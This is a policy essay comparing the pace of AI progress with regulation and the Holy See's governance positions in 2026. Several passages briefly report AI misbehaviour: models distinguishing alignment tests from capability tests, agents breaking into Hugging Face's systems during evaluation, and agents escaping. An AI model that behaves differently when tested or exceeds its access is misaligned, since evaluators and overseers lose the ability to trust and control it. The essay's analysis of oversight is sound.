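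METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on office work from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

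*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) quantifies the difference by comparing extrapolations of METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI in their own research. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated tasks are 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam is partly criticizing other people's extrapolations rather than METR's measurements, and two companies' internal tasks are not a standard benchmark. But a factor of 30 or 40 is about as large as all the growth in the Panel's fast case, so the kind of task a rule covers matters a great deal. METR's chart would be a poor guide for a law on layoffs, but it may be a fair one for a law on cyberattacks, since an attacker also has a well-defined goal and can tell when he has reached it.

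Broader evidence suggests that AI progress has sped up on most of what researchers measure. The Panel reproduces a chart of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines roughly 40 benchmarks. The index rose by 8.1 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures of capability. The exception was a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let it use outside tools. Developers have not recently trained their models for those conditions.

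### The pretraining-loss data

In November OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, which concerns pretraining. In this stage developers first train a language model to predict text, and "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale, and lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

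Loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers and successful actions, so it cannot show that AI is progressing seven times as fast. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Epoch AI's index sped up during those years, while loss alone would have suggested almost no progress.

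The cause of the recent drop is also disputed. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous researcher argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of accumulated research at once. On that view, part of the acceleration is catching up and should fade. Mowshowitz reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader capability indices show no such break, and METR's researchers have offered only a hypothesis about why.

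Nine months of data from one company can't settle whether AI is outrunning the rules. The figures make it less likely that AI is about to slow down, but the task-length and index data are stronger evidence of a widening gap because they cover a longer period.

### What the rules have done meanwhile

None of the three American state laws on frontier AI developers existed when governments adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and imposes fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

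Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Within about a year, American states went from requiring companies to describe their precautions to requiring independent checks of those precautions.

The rules seem to be partly catching up, but the audits don't start until 2028, about 18 months after the governor signed the law. At the Panel's two rates, the tasks AI agents can complete would become 6 to 23 times as long in that time. This matters more for rules that depend on a technical threshold, which can go out of date, than for a duty to report an incident within 72 hours, which works just as well for a model ten times as capable.

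California may already have this problem. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less, including some that advanced the frontier. Better training methods have made it possible to build good models below the threshold. Anthropic would still have duties as a developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but the duties that apply to each new frontier model may not cover the others.

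The European Union's AI Act is broader and older, but the European Commission has proposed delaying part of it. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due in August 2026. The Commission's *Digital Omnibus* of November 2025 proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, up to four years after the law entered into force instead of two. The Commission had a respectable reason, since the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready, but the missing standards are themselves an example of institutions failing to keep up.

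The main development in Washington was a voluntary White House accord on safety practices, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) lists independent audits among its standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, more critically summarised the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. A voluntary promise counts towards the "norms, institutions and safeguards" Formica spoke of, but a company can drop it more easily than it can avoid a law.

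Most countries have much less than this. The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. It also says that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand the changes. Both findings describe a single point in time, so they show a large gap but not whether it is growing.

Formica's claim holds up best for safeguards. METR reported in its November notes that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish tests of their alignment (whether they behave as people intend) from tests of their capability, often because the setting looks fake. Together with METR's trouble measuring long tasks, this suggests that testing is falling behind the systems. The picture is mixed for written norms, as American states are moving faster than they used to while the European timetable is slipping.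 Formica may well be right overall, but he stated his claim as fact when nobody has measured both how fast AI is advancing and how fast safeguards and norms are.

### Assessing a technology and licensing it

Formica's other claim, that a rigorous assessment is no obstacle to progress, is plainly true of the Panel, which can't delay any product.

Licensing, at the other extreme, bars a company from selling its product until an authority approves it. The American state laws fall in between. They require documents, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits, but they don't make a company wait for a permit. Much of the argument about whether assessment slows progress arises because people have different points on this scale in mind.

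METR's work shows that an assessment without legal force causes little delay. Measuring one model's time horizon takes at least one to two weeks, because METR has to set up access, run about a thousand attempts and check by hand for cheating. In the spring, developers had already released Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 when METR listed them as recent models it had not yet measured.

### The case that assessment does slow progress

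A critic of Formica could first point to the harm caused by waiting. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, reading with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than standard reading. If a programme that screens 100,000 women a year delays such a system for a year to run further checks, it misses about 140 cancers that screening could have found. People rarely blame regulators for this kind of harm because nobody knows which women were affected, so regulators have a standing incentive to require too much assessment.

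Assessment also has direct costs. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost a supplier about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification could add €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of between 5% and 9% of the system's value. A large company can spread these costs over many customers, but a small one may not be able to, so the rules could protect the companies they were meant to restrain. The Panel complains that some countries' AI laws contradict one another, and a company that sells in several of those countries may have to pay for much the same assessment more than once.

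The most serious objection is that assessment prepares the way for control. This was roughly what the United States feared when it voted against the Panel's members, and OpenAI's loss figures show how it can happen. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published them in a post that, as Kaplan describes it, also proposed "common limits" on loss and other measures. Each company would promise to stay below a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

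A limit based on a poor measure could also do harm. Lorica reports that Anthropic warned that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods. Such a limit could slow AI down without making it safer.

This is a strong case against careless licensing but a much weaker one against assessment. The 140 cancers are known only because researchers ran the trial. Before it, a hospital could not have known whether a system would find more cancers or fewer, and the harm from using the wrong one would have been just as invisible. Assessment also helps to lift controls, because a test showing that a system is safe in some use gives a government a reason to drop a rule it made out of caution. Without that evidence, the government may keep the rule or ban too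 much.

The objection about control is right about how politics works, but although measurement makes a limit possible, somebody still has to decide to impose it. Pachocki proposes limits that companies would adopt themselves. If a limit turned out to be justified, refusing to measure would not have reduced the danger. People who oppose assessment because they think governments will almost always misuse the results are being consistent, but their objection is to governments rather than to the tests.

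### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have more to lose from delay than anyone, so their behaviour in the autumn of 2026 is useful evidence on whether assessment slows progress. On 15 October Anthropic (2026), in *An update on independent evaluators*, announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI (2026), in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

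An evaluator inside a company can study a model during training, so the release doesn't have to wait for the assessment to start. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 25 days after its announcement. Nobody knows whether the model would have come out sooner without the evaluators, but they evidently didn't stop releases.

The arrangement has also produced findings that outsiders could hardly have reached. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from early November, which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If that is right, Formica's gap could widen, because a company whose models help build their successors could pull further ahead of any legislature. But the redactions prevent readers outside the company from checking how strong the evidence is.

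Two rich companies that chose their evaluators and agreed the terms are not a fair sample. They presumably accepted only as much scrutiny as they thought they could tolerate, and a small developer facing a compulsory audit might fare worse. New York's revenue threshold partly addresses that concern. Disclosure has drawbacks even for the largest companies, and Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the loss figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. He decided that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this, which is close to the view Formica had asked governments to take in June.

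## The Holy See's position on AI governance before and after the statement

By the time Formica asked governments to assess AI, the Holy See had spent six years urging companies to adopt ethical principles and more than two urging governments to regulate AI. His speech was one of its milder ones on the subject.

### From voluntary principles to a treaty

The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics institute, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics in February 2020. Microsoft and IBM were among the first to sign the voluntary pledge, whose principles include transparency, impartiality, inclusion and accountability. It imposes no legal duties on signatories and no penalties for falling short. But it gave the Holy See terms that its diplomats still use at the UN, and a working relationship with firms that build AI.

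Pope Francis made a much stronger request in his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, calling for a binding international treaty to regulate how people develop and use AI. Countries that joined would have to apply it even to companies that had never signed the Rome Call. That September, the month governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, Cardinal Parolin told the UN there was an "urgent need to regulate" AI. He wanted a framework for the whole life of an AI system that would address data protection, accountability, bias and employment, according to *Ending poverty, arms race and regulating AI are key priorities* (2024) in the Sunday Examiner, a Hong Kong Catholic newspaper. Christian (2025) reported in *Holy See warns global nuclear disarmament, AI regulation ‘imperative’ at UN* that Archbishop Caccia called for regulation again the following April.

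On 7 May 2025, while governments were still negotiating the terms of the Panel and the Global Dialogue, a Holy See delegate discussed both bodies at a UN forum in New York. The delegate's main concerns were that people who treat AI as the standard answer to every problem may stop helping and debating one another, and that richer people will get advanced, personalised tools while others struggle to get any service at all (Holy See Mission, 2025). In health care, this inequality would mean "medicine for the rich". The delegate therefore asked the international community to establish "common ethical guardrails" as it developed such bodies.

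Neither body can do this alone, because the Panel may not prescribe policy and the Dialogue can only discuss it. Formica's request in June 2026 was more modest, and the Panel could meet it.

Leo XIV became pope the day after the New York speech. That July, Parolin wrote on his behalf to the AI for Good summit, an annual UN conference in Geneva. Parolin called it "essential to assess" AI's ethical and anthropological implications, according to Vatican City State. In the same message, he asked for "regulatory frameworks centred on the human person", as the Sunday Examiner's *AI must have ethical management, protect the human person, pope says* (2025) reported.

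The Holy See has been most specific about weapons. In September 2025 Archbishop Paul Gallagher, who handles its relations with states, addressed the UN Security Council. He began with AI's potential to advance development, peace and human rights, according to the text from the Holy See Mission (2025). He also wanted a moratorium and a legally binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Independent Catholic News' *Statement by Archbishop Gallagher at UN Security Council Debate on AI* covers the speech.

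### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Global Dialogue, co-chaired by Estonia and El Salvador, met at Geneva's Palexpo centre on 6 and 7 July 2026. The 2026 AI for Good summit opened there on 7 July. The two events together drew more than 12,000 participants from over 170 countries, according to Christus Liberat's *AI for Good Summit 2026 Geneva report*. That figure doesn't separate the diplomats at the Dialogue from the summit's much broader public.

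On 19 June, El Salvador's delegate described the Dialogue as a place where governments and other interested parties could consider what the Panel's evidence meant for policy. The Dialogue's themes included safe and reliable AI, human rights, and the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't. Estonia's delegate hoped for a less fragmented conversation, with compatible national approaches. UN Transcripts has both statements.

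The Dialogue's formal product is a summary by the co-chairs, so the meeting set no common rules and placed no new obligations on the governments that attended. Governments might still have benefited, since an official who learns how another country audits hospital software can copy the idea without a treaty. UN Secretary-General Guterres was still asking for a global framework in November.

The organisers made room for the Panel's report. El Salvador's delegate mentioned a session to introduce it and said the organisers were looking for ways to involve the Panel in the thematic discussions. It is doubtful that the report changed what governments said, because they had it for only five days before the meeting, and many ministries would have needed that long to get a speech approved.

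It is hard to tell whether the Holy See's speech in Geneva drew on the Panel's report. Formica had hoped the report would inform the discussion there, but neither of the two Catholic news accounts of the speech mentions the Panel's findings. The speaker shared the Panel's concern about technology concentrated in a few companies. But the Vatican had raised that concern in *Antiqua et Nova* the year before, so the overlap doesn't show that he used the report.

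### What Balestrero meant by robust governance

Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Holy See's permanent observer in Geneva, called for "robust governance" in a speech on 7 July (de Carvalho, 2026, *Holy See*, Vatican News). Like Formica, he reassured his audience, saying that this did not mean "placing limits on AI as obstacles for their own sake". His reassurance was narrower than Formica's, because Formica had asked governments not to see assessment as an obstacle at all, while Balestrero ruled out only pointless obstacles, which leaves room for ones that protect people.

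Like the Vatican in *Antiqua et Nova*, he argued that only persons have "full moral causality", so they must answer for how they use AI. He wanted a chain of accountability from developers to the organisations that deploy a system. He also warned that concentrated technology could do more harm where ethical frameworks and capable institutions are missing.

Accepting this position would require more of a government than accepting Formica's. If a bank used AI to refuse loans, for example, someone would have to record who built the system, who tested it and who decided to rely on it, so that a rejected customer could find a person to answer for the decision. Many countries would need new laws to require this.

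### Oversight of every critical choice

Balestrero's most demanding request was for human oversight of every critical choice an automated system makes. Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat calls for ‘robust governance’ of AI* highlighted that line. Such oversight is difficult because, as Bengio had told the General Assembly on 19 June, people can't check an efficient agent every few minutes. An agent that worked for eight hours and stopped every five minutes would interrupt someone 96 times, which might leave little reason to delegate the job.

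Balestrero could accept that oversight slows work down, because he also said that speed and efficiency should not take precedence over human lives. That is a fair reply to the objection that oversight is inconvenient, but companies and governments would still be under pressure to skip the checks, since doing so gets the work done sooner. Bengio was presumably warning about that pressure, not excusing it.

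Whether Balestrero's demand is workable depends largely on which choices count as "critical". If a benefits office's software decides 10,000 claims a day and a caseworker needs ten minutes to check each one properly, checking them all would take about 208 caseworkers working eight-hour days. If only refusals count as critical and they make up 3% of decisions, seven caseworkers would be enough. Some wrongly approved claims would get through, but those errors mostly cost the office money and don't leave a family without food. The demand seems workable for decisions like these, where people can recognise the stakes in advance.

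Balestrero's demand is harder to apply to agents, because people may not know beforehand which step will be critical. When the agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems, presumably nobody had marked that step for human approval. A developer can partly avoid this problem by restricting actions instead of reviewing decisions. The agent may then work alone for hours, but it can't send money, delete records or connect to an outside network until a person approves that action. This would meet the demand without constant checking, provided the agent couldn't bypass the restrictions.

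The Holy See seems aware that a person who approves whatever the machine suggests provides little oversight. At a UN forum on 7 May 2026, its delegate quoted a warning from *Antiqua et Nova* that users should not become "overly dependent" on AI for decisions, and a request that algorithms be trustworthy and transparent (Holy See Mission, 2026). People can design better oversight, as in the Swedish breast-screening trial, where radiologists still read the scans.

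Oversight can also mean that a named person is held responsible afterwards for what an AI agent did. The agent can then run unsupervised for long periods, and Balestrero's argument about moral causality strictly requires no more than this. Being held responsible gives the person a reason to be careful beforehand, but it can't undo a death caused by a system, so the Holy See wants control in advance over decisions about life and death.

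### Parolin and the concept of limits

In mid-September, Parolin called for international cooperation on AI, in remarks reported in The Catholic Herald's *Cardinal Parolin on AI*. On 23 September he addressed a UN meeting on AI and human development, in a speech quoted in Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Parolin addresses UN meetings on AI, Declaration on Right to Development*. Like Formica, he started from the encyclical's idea that technologies are hard to assess because they advance unpredictably. Formica had used this idea to welcome the Panel, while Parolin concluded that people must "embrace the concept of limits", which he conceded "may initially seem contrary to the very idea of progress".

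Parolin's conclusion needs another premise, because the benefits are as uncertain as the harms. As with the Panel's evidence dilemma, uncertainty favours holding back only if some of the harms would be very bad or irreversible. Parolin probably had that in mind, since he was discussing long-term effects on human dignity, but he would need to argue for it to persuade a sceptical finance minister.

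It is also unclear what Parolin wanted to limit. Orendain (2026) reported in the OSV News article *Vatican's top diplomat pushes 2-state solution, 'limits' on AI* that he had called for limits on the fast pace of development, but the passage that Catholic Culture quotes doesn't mention speed. Just before that passage, Parolin said that sparing people repetitive or burdensome tasks must not come at the expense of their "irreplaceable role", so he may have been thinking of limits on replacing people. A cap on computing power, a ban on some uses and a rule that a nurse must stay on the ward would all be limits, but they would affect different people.

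Parolin was clearer about who should act, saying it was up to the international community to "govern and orient" the changes. He warned that otherwise those with the most technical and economic resources might impose their own vision of reality on everyone else.

### Nuclear weapons and the Pope's October address

The Holy See has argued most precisely for human control in its speeches on nuclear weapons. It was already doing so on 29 April 2026, in a statement from the Holy See Mission (2026). Archbishop El-Kassis, by then permanent observer in New York, repeated the argument on 29 September. Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat rues AI integration into nuclear weapons amid rising rhetoric* quotes him as saying that AI leaves less time for decisions and adds "new sources of error and opacity", which may raise the risk of escalation.

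This explains how a human can be in charge and still have little control. A president who has ten minutes to respond to a warning that no adviser can explain has the authority to decide but little basis for a decision. AI might also help, for example by identifying a false alarm sooner, so its effect depends on how a military uses it. But an error here could be the worst that people ever make, which is the premise missing from Parolin's speech.

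On 19 October El-Kassis repeated that humans must keep effective and responsible control, according to *Vatican calls for nuclear disarmament, warns of AI risks* (Dhawa, 2026), a report by Syria's state news agency. He added that reducing nuclear risks is no substitute for abolishing nuclear weapons, so human control is only his second-best solution.

The Holy See's other October speeches were gentler. At an event on the encyclical, Balestrero said that technology will shape the future but "should not decide what kind of future it is", according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat*. Another Holy See diplomat asked for more training and technology transfer to poorer countries, as Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat calls for international cooperation to bridge digital divide* reported. This request suggests that the Holy See does not simply want less AI.

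The Pope brought these themes together on 30 October, at a meeting that the Pontifical Academy for Life organised with the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*, Leo XIV (2026) said that people have a responsibility to guide AI's applications, change them and, when necessary, refuse them. He considers a reliable system that serves people more valuable than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. He also opposed giving AI systems legal personhood, because anyone they harmed would then confront a faceless entity.

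Leo used stricter language about oversight than Balestrero had. He said human control over decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must be effective, informed and responsible, and that an official who signs whatever the computer suggests would not provide such control. His examples were a person on a list of suspects or targets and a person in a border-control database. He encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

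Leo said that people already know many of the right principles, and that the most urgent problem is the lack of institutions to put them into practice. The Associated Press, in Newsday's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026), quotes him asking for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability", so that people can challenge decisions and get a remedy for harm. He may be a little optimistic about the principles. Governments that all endorse human dignity still disagree about autonomous weapons, and creating an institution would not by itself settle that disagreement.

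Members of the Vatican's AI commission also took part in the October meeting. The commission brings together four Vatican departments and three academies, and first met on 17 June, two days before Formica spoke. According to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026), its first tasks could include mapping existing projects and working on guidelines for the Holy See's use of AI. The commission is mainly a coordinating body, but those guidelines could show whether the Vatican can apply the oversight it asks of others to itself.

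### Whether the position changed

The Holy See supported both assessment and limits throughout, although its June speech emphasized assessment and its September speech emphasized limits. Francis had called for a binding treaty two and a half years before Formica spoke, and Parolin had called for regulation and Gallagher for a moratorium on autonomous weapons. Leo's message of July 2025 combined assessment with regulation. Formica stressed assessment because he was addressing a body whose role is limited to it.

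The Holy See's position varies at least as much by subject as by date. It wants people to study civilian AI systems, take responsibility for them and share their benefits, but it wants a ban on autonomous weapons. It seeks the firmest limits on subjects outside the Panel's mandate, so its diplomats don't expect the Panel's evidence to settle every question.

The Holy See's tone hardened after June. Formica and Balestrero had both reassured governments about obstacles, but by September Parolin was asking governments to accept what looks like an obstacle. In October Leo talked about refusing some applications and building institutions. He was more practical than Francis in one respect, because he named functions that a treaty would have to provide, such as independent oversight and remedies. But the Holy See still left largely open how strict the limits on civilian AI should be.

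### The choices in November 2026

Three events in November showed how governments might respond to such requests. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

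The Paris Call is closer to the Rome Call than to anything Leo asked for in October. The phrase "where appropriate" seems to let a company decide when outsiders may test its model, in which case the oversight would not be independent. The shared alerts could still be useful, because a developer that learns how another's agents escaped can check its own systems the same week.

On 23 November Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That is much closer to Leo's request. A year is very little time, given that governments took eleven months after the Compact to agree on the terms of a panel with no regulatory power.

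Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026) reports that four days earlier, President Trump had told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Earlier in the month, he had said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). These statements are consistent if by guardrails he means light or voluntary measures, and his position fits the American vote against the Panel's members in February.

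Balestrero's "robust governance" is broader than Trump's "robust regulation", and companies could adopt some of it voluntarily. But someone harmed by an AI system usually needs a law to hold its developer accountable, so the two men probably disagree about substance. Governments that side with Guterres would then have to choose between a framework weak enough for the United States to join and a stronger one that leaves out the country with most of the leading developers. A strong framework could still affect American companies that want to sell in the countries that joined.

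### What an observer without a vote can do

The Holy See's lack of a vote in the General Assembly matters less than it may seem, because the Assembly's resolutions are rarely binding and the Holy See can join treaties, which bind their members. In 2017 it ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons. It is also a full party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. Those states decide by consensus, so the Holy See's agreement counts as much as any other state's, but states that want to keep autonomous weapons can block the ban Leo has proposed.

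The nuclear example is also discouraging because, as Catholic Culture notes, the United States and other leading nuclear powers are not parties to the weapons ban or the test-ban treaty, both of which the Holy See supports. A treaty can strengthen a norm even if these states don't join, but it doesn't remove their weapons. An AI treaty without the United States and China could be similarly limited.

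There is good evidence that people listen to the Holy See. Ressa said that she and others had read the encyclical. On 8 July the Holy See's Geneva mission held an event about it at the AI for Good summit. According to Christus Liberat, the participants included the head of the UN's telecommunications agency and a co-chair of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. *Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* (2026), written for the summit, describes the encyclical as the result of listening to scientists, engineers, officials, parents and teachers. The Vatican can bring such people together partly because it doesn't sell AI or compete to build it.

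Max Tegmark, a physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said at the October meeting that the Vatican could "help steer AI development" with strong moral leadership. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also took part, said developers must turn away from building superhuman machines before it is too late. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI* quotes both. Tegmark's institute co-organised the event, so his praise is an ally's hope rather than evidence of the Vatican's influence. Campaigners may also be influencing the Vatican, since the meeting gave them a chance to press their case on the Pope's advisers.

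Evidence that the Holy See had changed a decision would be, for example, a government citing the encyclical to explain a vote, or negotiators adopting a clause that the Holy See had proposed. Guterres's call resembles Leo's address, which came 24 days earlier, but the resemblance is weak evidence of influence because an advisory group that Guterres set up in 2023 had already proposed international bodies for AI. The May 2025 request is a better test, because the Holy See named the two bodies while governments were still writing their terms. Governments later created both, as they had already promised, and gave neither the power to set guardrails.
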